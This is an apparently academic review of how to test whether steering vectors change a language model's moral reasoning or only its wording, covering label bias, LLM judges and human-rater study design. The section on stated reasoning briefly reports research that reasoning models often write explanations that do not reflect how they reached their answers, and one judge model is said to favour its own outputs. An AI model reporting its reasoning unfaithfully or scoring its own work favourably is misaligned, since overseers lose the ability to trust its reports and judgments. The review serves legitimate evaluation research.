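A steering vector that affects only register might make a model say "the moral law forbids deception" instead of "don't lie", but it should not change the model's decisions. Nor should it change the model's answers to logic puzzles or multiple-choice questions, where solemn phrasing cannot affect the answer. If steering changes any of these, it has probably changed more than wording. But a vector can also change a decision without changing the model's reasoning, for example by making the word "no" more likely.

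### Verdicts where two views conflict and where they agree

Kantians and utilitarians disagree about lying to a friend who will never find out, for example because she is dying. A model that has started to reason like a Kantian should change its verdicts in cases like this and keep its verdicts in cases where the two views agree.

The conflict cases need to include some where the Kantian answer is "yes" and some where it is "no". Many Kantian verdicts are prohibitions, so a vector that made a model say "no" more often would seem to make it more Kantian. An example of a "yes" case is whether a borrower should repay a loan that a rich lender has forgotten. A Kantian would insist on repaying it, while a utilitarian might tell the borrower to give the money to charity. The table gives invented percentages of "yes" answers for an unsteered model and for two steering vectors.

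| Question | Kantian verdict | Utilitarian verdict | Unsteered | Vector that changes the reasons | Vector that favours "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I lie to a dying friend who will never find out? | No | Yes | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Must I repay a rich lender who has forgotten the loan? | Yes | No | 50% | 85% | 15% |
| May I lie to a friend who will soon find out? | No | No | 10% | 10% | 2% |
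| Must I repay a poor lender who needs the money? | Yes | Yes | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The two vectors have the same effect on the first question. Averaged over both conflict questions, the share of Kantian verdicts rises by (40 + 35)/2 = 37.5 points when the reasons change, but by only (40 − 35)/2 = 2.5 points when the vector favours "no". The last question also shows the second vector's bias towards "no", because support for repaying the poor lender falls from 90% to 50% although both theories require repayment. Shi's ten scenarios may have lacked this balance.

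Even balanced verdicts don't identify the reasons behind them. Someone who obeys religious rules against lying and stealing could give all four Kantian verdicts. The wording of an explanation can also influence the verdict that follows it, since "no" is the natural continuation once a model has written "the moral law forbids". Asking for the verdict before the explanation prevents this. Unchanged verdicts don't prove that the reasons stayed the same, either. In the case of the student suspected of cheating, a Kantian prompt changed the model's reasons but not its choice.

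Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, built 640 cases in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. Counting lives can decide between one person and five, but not between groups of equal size. An LLM judge sorted the models' reasons into 16 kinds, half consequentialist (based on outcomes) and half deontological. In every model, the reasons were more consequentialist when the groups differed in size. A steered and an unsteered model should therefore answer the same cases, or a difference in the cases could be mistaken for an effect of steering.

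A single decision in these cases also reveals little about the model's reasoning. A model might save a boy rather than an elderly man because the boy has more years to live, which the researchers class as a consequentialist reason, or because the boy is more vulnerable, which they class as deontological. Saving five people rather than one doesn't rule out deontological reasoning either, since many deontologists accept saving the larger group when doing so wrongs nobody.

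### A vector that favours one label

A push toward one answer is easier to detect in tasks with a known solution. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) used a logic test in which a model decides whether a premise entails or contradicts a second statement. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B answered "entailment" almost every time. It recognised none of the 4,957 contradictions but still got about 70% of the questions right, because about 70% were entailments.

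To correct this, the researchers built a vector from contradictions that the model had classified correctly, with worked examples in the prompt, and others that it had got wrong. Applying the vector only to contradiction questions raised accuracy on them from 0 to 100%. Taken alone, this looks like a repaired ability to reason.

Their check, called cross-rule transfer, applies the same vector to related questions that the model already answers correctly. A repair should not lower accuracy on these questions. But on 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector had biased the model toward one label, and the model labelled 298 entailments as contradictions.

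The way they built the vector explains this. Every correct answer in the contrast ended in "contradiction" and every wrong one in "entailment", so the subtraction captured the difference between the labels. A Kant vector would have the same fault if most of the Kantian answers used to build it were "no" and most of the neutral ones were "yes".

Two further tests support the diagnosis. On three other reasoning benchmarks, directly raising the model's score for the favoured label gave exactly the same accuracy as steering. In the second test, applying the vector only to the final label corrected all the contradictions, while applying it only to the preceding reasoning corrected none.

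The paper is inconsistent about the effect of dose. According to the text, no dose restores accuracy on contradictions without ruining it on entailments, but a table and an appendix report perfect accuracy at doses from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5, the dose used in the main test. If a moderate dose did get both kinds of question right, favouring a label would have been a useful correction, because the model would already have distinguished the cases internally and needed only a slight bias toward that label to answer correctly. The result at 1.5 still shows that perfect accuracy on the target questions can hide serious damage on others.

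Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. A vector too weak to change anything would pass, as it would in an equivalence test, so experimenters also need to show an improvement on the target questions. The check also requires questions that the model answers well before steering. Qwen-3.5-9B got only 45.2% of the entailments right before steering, which raised the score to 74.2%, but the researchers warn against treating that as a valid test.

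### Principled language and the choices that go with it

Even without steering, models tend to discuss moral questions in elevated language. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 unsteered models under three kinds of prompt and collected more than 600 answers. LLM judges assigned each answer to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which classify the reasons people give, from fear of punishment (stage 1) through respect for rules (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6).

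The judges placed 86% of the answers in the two highest stages, 5 and 6, compared with only about 20% of people in the paper's comparison figures. Some models also gave reasons from stages 5 and 6 for choices the researchers considered typical of stages 3 and 4. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Kasat and colleagues hypothesize that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They say that their experiments directly demonstrate only the language.

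Judges assigned the stages by reading that language, and no human readers checked their ratings. The three judges gave similar average stages (5.35, 5.42 and 5.47), but all three could have responded to words like "dignity" and "universal rights". Similar averages also don't show that the judges agreed on individual answers.

The reasons and choices matched better than the name "ventriloquism" suggests. Their association was 0.61 by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and Kasat and colleagues call that strong. The mismatches also depend on the assumption that each stage has typical choices. In one comparison, the researchers expected people who reason from principles to break rules. But Kohlberg's stages concern reasons, and two people at the same stage can disagree about whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. A Kantian who kept a promise on principle could therefore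 count as inconsistent.

Kasat and colleagues also argue that the models don't really respond to the dilemmas, because each model's stage hardly varied from one dilemma to another. But almost all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, and almost all followed it in the dilemma about a doctor telling the truth. A model's reasoning can also change while its stage stays the same, because two stage 5 answers can contain quite different arguments.

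Several of the paper's figures conflict. The divergence between the models' stages and people's is 0.20 to 0.76 in one graph's caption, but the average in the text is 0.71, and in another caption every model exceeds 0.60. The published overall percentages give a divergence of about 0.36, or 0.60 after the square root that some software takes, so the paper may mix two versions of the measure. The paper also reports that a coding model, with less moral training, scored lower than comparable general models, but in its table the coding model averages 5.33 and Qwen3-32B, the general model closest to it in size, averages 5.00.

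The study is still relevant to steering experiments, because if an unsteered model already writes about dignity and universal principles, the same language in a steered answer is weak evidence that steering worked. Kasat and colleagues suggest testing models on pairs of dilemmas in which the more impressive-sounding answer leads to the wrong action.

### Testing the same trait in several formats

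A real change of outlook should appear in more than one format. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tested this for emotions and personality traits in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. To measure an emotion in free text, they asked the model to describe its feelings, invent a memory or complete an ambiguous story, then had GPT-4o label the emotion in the result. In a separate questionnaire, the model picked its current emotion from a list. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B.

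| Method | Target emotion in free text | Target emotion chosen from a list | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Vector at every layer | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Stronger vector at every layer | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Further training on emotional text | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |

The vector applied at every layer and the one applied at two middle layers did about equally well in free text. When the model chose an emotion from the list, however, one vector almost never led it to pick the target and the other almost always did. Free text alone would not have shown this difference. The researchers built the two vectors from different data, so the choice of layers may not be the only cause.

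The questionnaire is not a deeper test than free text, though. A vector that only made the word "angry" more likely could score 100% on it, and steering at every layer may have disrupted the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues consider this format less informative for most practical uses. The comparison does show that success in one format doesn't guarantee success in another.

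For personality, they compared a questionnaire, written advice about everyday situations and a classifier of writing style. Models with further training did well on the questionnaire but worse on the other two measures. For extraversion, vectors at a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on both advice and writing style. The advice comes closest to testing decisions, but GPT-4o scored it, so the tone of the advice could still have raised the score.

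Some of the published answers show that steering can make a model's tone warmer without clearly making its advice more considerate. In one example, a user asks what to do about a team member who isn't doing a fair share of the work. The unsteered model recommends talking privately and working out a plan together. Steered toward high agreeableness, it recommends addressing the matter respectfully, either one-on-one or in a group discussion. Steered toward low agreeableness, it recommends a private talk that sets clear expectations. The high-agreeableness answer sounds kinder, but it drops the plan and allows the user to raise the problem in front of others. One example can't show how often this happens, and the models were already highly agreeable, which left little room for improvement.

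In other examples, steering does change the advice. When a user asks whether to keep paying a younger cousin's tuition fees, steering toward high conscientiousness produces a warning about financial dependence, while steering toward low conscientiousness produces advice to keep paying. But the change isn't always specific to the trait. When an anxious user asks about learning a language, the unsteered response is encouraging, but steering toward either high or low neuroticism produces a suggestion to wait. If opposite vectors move the advice in the same direction, the cause may be something they share or the disruption from steering itself.

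Tests of safety and fairness have the same difficulties. Steering Llama toward agreeableness made it agree with stereotypes more often. This changed what it endorsed, but could also reflect a general tendency to agree. In another test, a model steered toward joy corrected a misconception, but the evaluating model marked the answer wrong because it dwelt on happy experiences. Tone can therefore affect the score even in a test of behaviour, if another model has to interpret the answer.

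### Steering that changes accuracy

The strongest evidence against treating style as superficial comes from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, along a direction associated with surprise in conversation. They found this direction with a sparse autoencoder. It is active on words such as "Oh!", and 65.7% of the contexts where it was active were conversational.

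The model played an arithmetic game in which it had to reach a target number using a given set of numbers. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 problems, steering toward surprise raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and steering away from it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Each problem has different numbers, so favouring one answer can't explain the gain. Steering along randomly chosen conversational directions helped much less, though on average it raised accuracy about four points more than steering along non-conversational ones.

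The steered model also checked its work and abandoned failed attempts more often. In a statistical model of the results, checking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target accounted for about a fifth of the gain in accuracy (0.066 out of 0.294). That estimate rests on correlations between these behaviours and success, because the researchers didn't vary the behaviours separately. More attempts help in a game where a model can tell whether it has reached the target. The same steering might do less for a moral question, where trying again doesn't reveal which answer is right.

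Still, the experiment shows that a direction associated with a manner of speaking can affect how a model solves a problem. After a model writes "Oh!" or "Wait", it is natural for the text to continue with a second look at the problem. The word "maxim" might similarly lead a model to write about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Researchers could test this by inserting the word into an unsteered answer and letting the model continue. If it then produced Kantian reasons, the vocabulary would have helped change the content.

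Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, approached the problem from the side of content. They gave models the same proofs in ordinary language and in logical symbols, then looked for 32 directions along which the internal states for the two versions were most closely correlated. Since the versions share an argument but look quite different, these directions should depend less on wording. To steer, the researchers strengthened the part of the model's state that lies along them:

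new h = h + λ × ‖h‖ × Ph / ‖Ph‖

Here h is the internal state, Ph is its part along the shared directions, ‖h‖ and ‖Ph‖ are their lengths, and λ sets the strength of the addition. If h is (3, 4, 0) and the shared directions cover only the first coordinate, then Ph is (3, 0, 0) and ‖h‖ is 5. With λ at 0.1, the new state is (3.5, 4, 0). Unlike an ordinary steering vector, this addition depends on what the model is already representing.

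Across five models and four logic tests, steering raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11 points. Random directions gave no consistent gain, and reversing the steering sharply lowered accuracy. Directions learned from artificial puzzles also helped on tests written for people. In Llama-3.1-8B, they raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.8% on multiple-choice questions from LogiQA 2.0 and from 53.4% to 56.6% on ReClor. These gains are small, but favouring one answer letter would not normally produce them if the correct answers were spread evenly over the options. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, hardly changed (65.2% to 65.0%).

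Llama also used "think", "know", "assume" and similar verbs 16.7% less often, and "so" 18.3% more often. A change in style after steering therefore doesn't rule out a change in reasoning, and someone who looked only at the vocabulary would have missed the more important effect.

However, better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better logic. Fang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't finish within 1,024 tokens. Chains of reasoning that were wrong without steering became almost ten steps shorter with it, and in the published example the unsteered model keeps repeating that it can't draw a conclusion. Some of the gain may therefore come from stopping loops. The researchers mainly scored final answers and left the correctness of the intermediate steps to future work.

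Lower accuracy is even harder to interpret, because steering may have damaged the model. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked a model steered to be angry about Google's origins, it correctly denied that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak had founded the company, but then named the founders as "Larry Mullen" and "a total idiot". This error is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of whether the model reasons as an angry person would.

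### Stated reasoning and the process behind it

When a steered model gives a Kantian argument and then the matching verdict, the argument may not have produced the verdict, because a model can generate a plausible argument for a decision that depended on something else. Kasat and colleagues reported mismatches in which the stated reasons seemed not to fit the choice. When the reasons do fit, reading the answer more carefully won't reveal whether the decision depended on them.

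Samway and colleagues found that models tended to give more deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding, and shifted toward consequentialist ones when they decided first and explained afterwards. An explanation written after a decision can't have caused it. The shift doesn't prove that the later explanations were false, because the order may also have affected how the models decided. But a steering study could report a different ethical theory just because the model explained its decision afterwards instead of reasoning first.

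Reasons written before a decision can also have no effect on it. In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, steering the final label was enough to change the verdict, whatever reasoning the model had already written. Kasat and colleagues cite broader evidence from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025), which reports that even models trained to reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, often write reasoning that does not reflect how they reached their answers.

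Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons affect its verdicts by applying a Kant vector only while the model writes those reasons, then switching it off before the verdict. If the verdicts in conflict cases became more Kantian, the effect would have passed through the reasoning stage. If they changed only when the vector was active during the verdict, the written reasons would be a poor explanation for them.

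The first result still wouldn't show whether the model had followed the argument or the Kantian vocabulary. To find out, researchers could rewrite the steered model's reasons in plain words, remove any stated conclusion and give the text to the unsteered model to finish. A Kantian verdict would show that the reasons can lead the unsteered model to that decision without the Kantian vocabulary. It wouldn't prove that the steered model had reached its original decision in the same way.

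## What human readers can and cannot tell

Researchers usually check a judge model by comparing its scores with people's, and treat any disagreement as the judge's error. This makes sense only where people judge better than the model. Readers' impressions are the standard for register, since the Kantian register is whatever sounds Kantian to people who know Kant. But their impressions are only evidence of whether a text's reasons are Kantian. If many readers rate a welfare argument as Kantian, they are wrong, and a judge model corrected to match them would repeat their mistake.

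### Telling Dennett from a model of Dennett

An early test with philosophical readers used a model that was fine-tuned rather than steered. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Readers then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, which they would do 20% of the time by guessing.

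| Readers | Number | Correct | Estimated share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 39% |
| Philosophy blog readers | 302 | 48% | 35% |
| Lay participants | 98 | 24% | 5% |

The last column corrects for guessing. If readers recognise a share k of the answers and guess the rest, the share they get right is k + 0.2(1 − k). The lay participants had the slightly different task of finding the answer by an "actual human philosopher".

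Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the experts to identify Dennett's own answer 80% of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts picked one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The researchers concluded that the texts were hard to tell apart, but they did not conclude that the model reasoned like Dennett. They also did not consider the experiment a Turing test, because readers saw single answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

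Identifying an author is different from assessing an argument. An expert might recognise Dennett by a favourite phrase, or reject an answer because it gets his view wrong, and the expert's success rate counts both. Training on Dennett's books can teach a model his views as well as his phrases, so an answer that fooled an expert may have stated a view that Dennett held.

Text written by more recent models is still hard to identify. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, participants read justifications for moral and other choices and tried to tell whether a person or a language model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

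Philosophers have also read newer models' work, but not blind. *How much trouble are we in with the ChatGPT5?* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, called a model's essay on T. M. Scanlon's moral theory "alarmingly competent". In the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which closes on 31 October 2026, a committee including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge essays written mainly by AI. The judges will know this, so the contest can't show whether they would rate the same argument differently under a human name or in plainer words.

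### Confident answers from imitation models

Readers without specialist knowledge can mistake a confident manner for knowledge. In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were almost as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

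Factual knowledge had not improved. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the largest model scored 20 before this broad imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models' style changed far more. GPT-4 classified 57% of answers as authoritative in tone before the training and 98% after it. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% before training. In one example, both models explain the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly right and the imitation model's is completely wrong.

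The crowd workers were partly right, since the imitation models stayed on task while the original models often failed to follow instructions. The factual test also used different questions from the ones the workers saw, so it doesn't prove that they overrated any particular answer. But when GPT-4 was the judge, its ratings followed the same trends as the workers' ratings. Agreement with the workers would therefore have been poor evidence that GPT-4 was judging knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues recommended using experts and harder prompts.

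### Hearing a steered tone

In January 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center published what they describe as the first human evaluation of steering, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a version of Llama 3 8B toward six emotions on 19 writing tasks, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people, ten per task, who scored each text from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility.

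| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at the highest dose | Correlation with a classifier | Reliability of one reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 | 0.43 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 | 0.36 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 | 0.24 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.42 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 | 0.33 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 | 0.05 |

Readers noticed every emotion except surprise. The texts stayed clear up to a dose of about 0.15, but the emotions were still faint at that dose, with average ratings of 1.98 for disgust, 2.17 for fear and 1.63 for anger. As the emotions grew stronger, the texts became harder to understand. At the highest dose, comprehensibility had fallen from 5.83 to 2.77 for disgust and to about 4.1 for anger and fear.

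The abstract gives an average correlation of 0.776 as evidence that automatic scores can stand in for human ratings of text quality. In the results, however, that figure compares readers' emotion ratings with an emotion classifier's scores. The researchers calculated each correlation from only eight averages, one per dose, so a high value shows that both scores rise with the dose, not that the classifier and the readers agree about individual texts. For quality, the paper reports that the human and automatic curves began to fall at about the same dose.

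Readers often perceived a neighbouring emotion too. At the highest dose, the anger vector raised anger ratings by 2.19 points and disgust ratings by 1.98, and a researcher who had asked only about anger would have missed the rise in disgust. The anger vector's selectivity against disgust was therefore only 0.21, compared with 2.61 for the disgust vector against anger.

The experiment tests whether people perceive tone. Nobody asked them to ignore the emotion and judge what the text claimed, so it doesn't test whether they can discount tone. Steering also changed the content. Asked to describe a family's day in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about spaghetti, board games and *The Cosby Show*. Steered toward anger, it wrote about children who wear the same clothes every day and a mother who can't afford a washing machine. Readers who found this text angrier may have been responding to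 the family's poverty as well as to the wording.

### What experts add

Expert readers can recognise a misapplied doctrine. For example, a steered model might write that Kant's universal-law test forbids lying to a friend because people would be unhappier if everyone lied. A layperson may accept this as Kantian, but someone who knows Kant will notice that it is a welfare argument.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal and compared an examining committee's marks with GPT-4o's. The two gave similar marks for language and style but differed sharply on substance. GPT-4o was given the correct legal analysis, yet it largely overlooked the legal and logical errors that the committee found. It gave Claude's work 90 points and the work of Bielik, a Polish model, 85, although the committee considered Bielik's much worse.

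Newer judges also differ from experts. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts compared research questions from published work with questions written by GPT-5.5. They remarked that many of the generated questions copied the form of a research gap but were less original. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, while agreement between an expert and a judge was as low as 22%. *LitReview Arena* (2026) reports that experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while a Qwen judge rated them far below GPT-5.2's. Its researchers suspect that the judge scored fluency as if it were quality.

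Adding more judges may not help. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared blinded medical specialists with three language-model judges. The average correlation between the judge's and the specialists' rankings of the tools was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. Combining judges gave a correlation of −0.07.

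### Where experts are unreliable

These comparisons use expert judgments as the correct answers, but experts often disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts comparing the same research reports agreed 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. The study used only ten pairs of reports, and the interval around the judge's figure runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may not agree with experts more often than they agree with each other.

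*BriefMe* (2025) found so little consensus among experts rating legal arguments that its researchers had a qualified reviewer assess the ratings. For summaries of arguments, the reviewer gave the judge's ratings an average of 4.6 out of 5 and the experts' ratings between 2.4 and 4.2. Because the reviewer was one of the paper's authors, this is weaker evidence than an outside assessment.

*A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), an essay on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, argues that philosophers have limited ability to follow nuances even slightly outside their specialties, and so partly rely on who wrote a text when deciding how far to trust it. If so, a philosopher of mind reading an anonymous Kantian argument can't use the author's identity to judge it, and may give more weight to an assured tone and the right terms, as a judge model can.

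There is less direct evidence that experts defer to fluent, assured prose than that crowd workers do, though the halo effects among Thorndike's managers and the human essay raters suggest that experts could too. But experts may also prefer a model's answer because they find its arguments better. *The expert moat, blind-tested*, a web summary of a study by Salinas and colleagues, describes sixteen law professors who preferred AI answers to other professors' answers in 75% of blind comparisons. According to the summary, length, clarity and other stylistic features did not fully explain the preference.

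### How to set up a human study

A human study of a Kant vector needs two groups of readers. One group scores the reasons and should know the relevant theories. The other scores the wording against sample passages and doesn't need to know any philosophy. Using different people keeps a reader's rating of one from influencing their rating of the other. The first group still sees the wording, so the study should also include rewrites of the answers in neutral wording. Each reader should see only one version of an answer, because comparing the two would reveal what had changed.

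Readers should not know which answers came from a steered model, which vector the experimenter used or how the judge scored them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which reports that users' ratings of language models reflect expectations more than performance, used similar blinding to check its judge. Three raters scored participants' work without knowing which model had helped, how the researchers had presented that model or what score the judge had given. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the raters' average for image generation but only about 0.16 for each of two writing tasks.

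Even when the labels are hidden, readers may recognize a steered answer from a phrase such as "moral law". After readers rate the answers, researchers can test for this by asking them to guess which ones were steered. If readers guess accurately for the original answers but not for the rewrites, the ratings of the rewrites are more trustworthy.

Readers who score an answer's reasons should also answer specific questions about it: which consideration decides the case, whether the answer applies the principle correctly, and, if the case involves a friend, whether the advice would change if the friend could never find out. Researchers should mix in answers whose reasons they already know, including a welfare argument written in Kantian language. If readers rate that argument as Kantian, researchers should not use those readers' ratings to correct a judge.

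The number of readers matters too. If one reader's ratings have reliability r, the average of k readers has a reliability of about

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r at 0.24, the figure for sadness in the steering study, the average rating from three readers has a reliability of 0.49, and the average from ten has 0.76. Two readers, the number in Soumik's markdown check, would give only 0.39. Averaging reduces random disagreement but not a bias that all the readers share, so ten readers who trust solemn prose could agree closely and still be wrong.

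A Kantian prompt is a useful comparison because it should produce answers with real Kantian reasons. These invented averages show how the comparison helps interpret the ratings.

| Invented content ratings | Original answers | Neutral rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10 | 10 |
| Kant vector | 45 | 18 |
| Kantian prompt | 85 | 80 |

The Kant vector raises the rating by 35 points in the original answers but by only 8 in the rewrites. Steering probably changed mainly the wording, and the expert readers gave credit for it. It is less likely that the rewriter deleted many of the reasons. The prompted answers lost only 5 points when rewritten, so the rewriter usually keeps Kantian reasons when they are present. Researchers should therefore correct the judge against the ratings of the rewrites, because matching the ratings of the originals would teach it the readers' bias.
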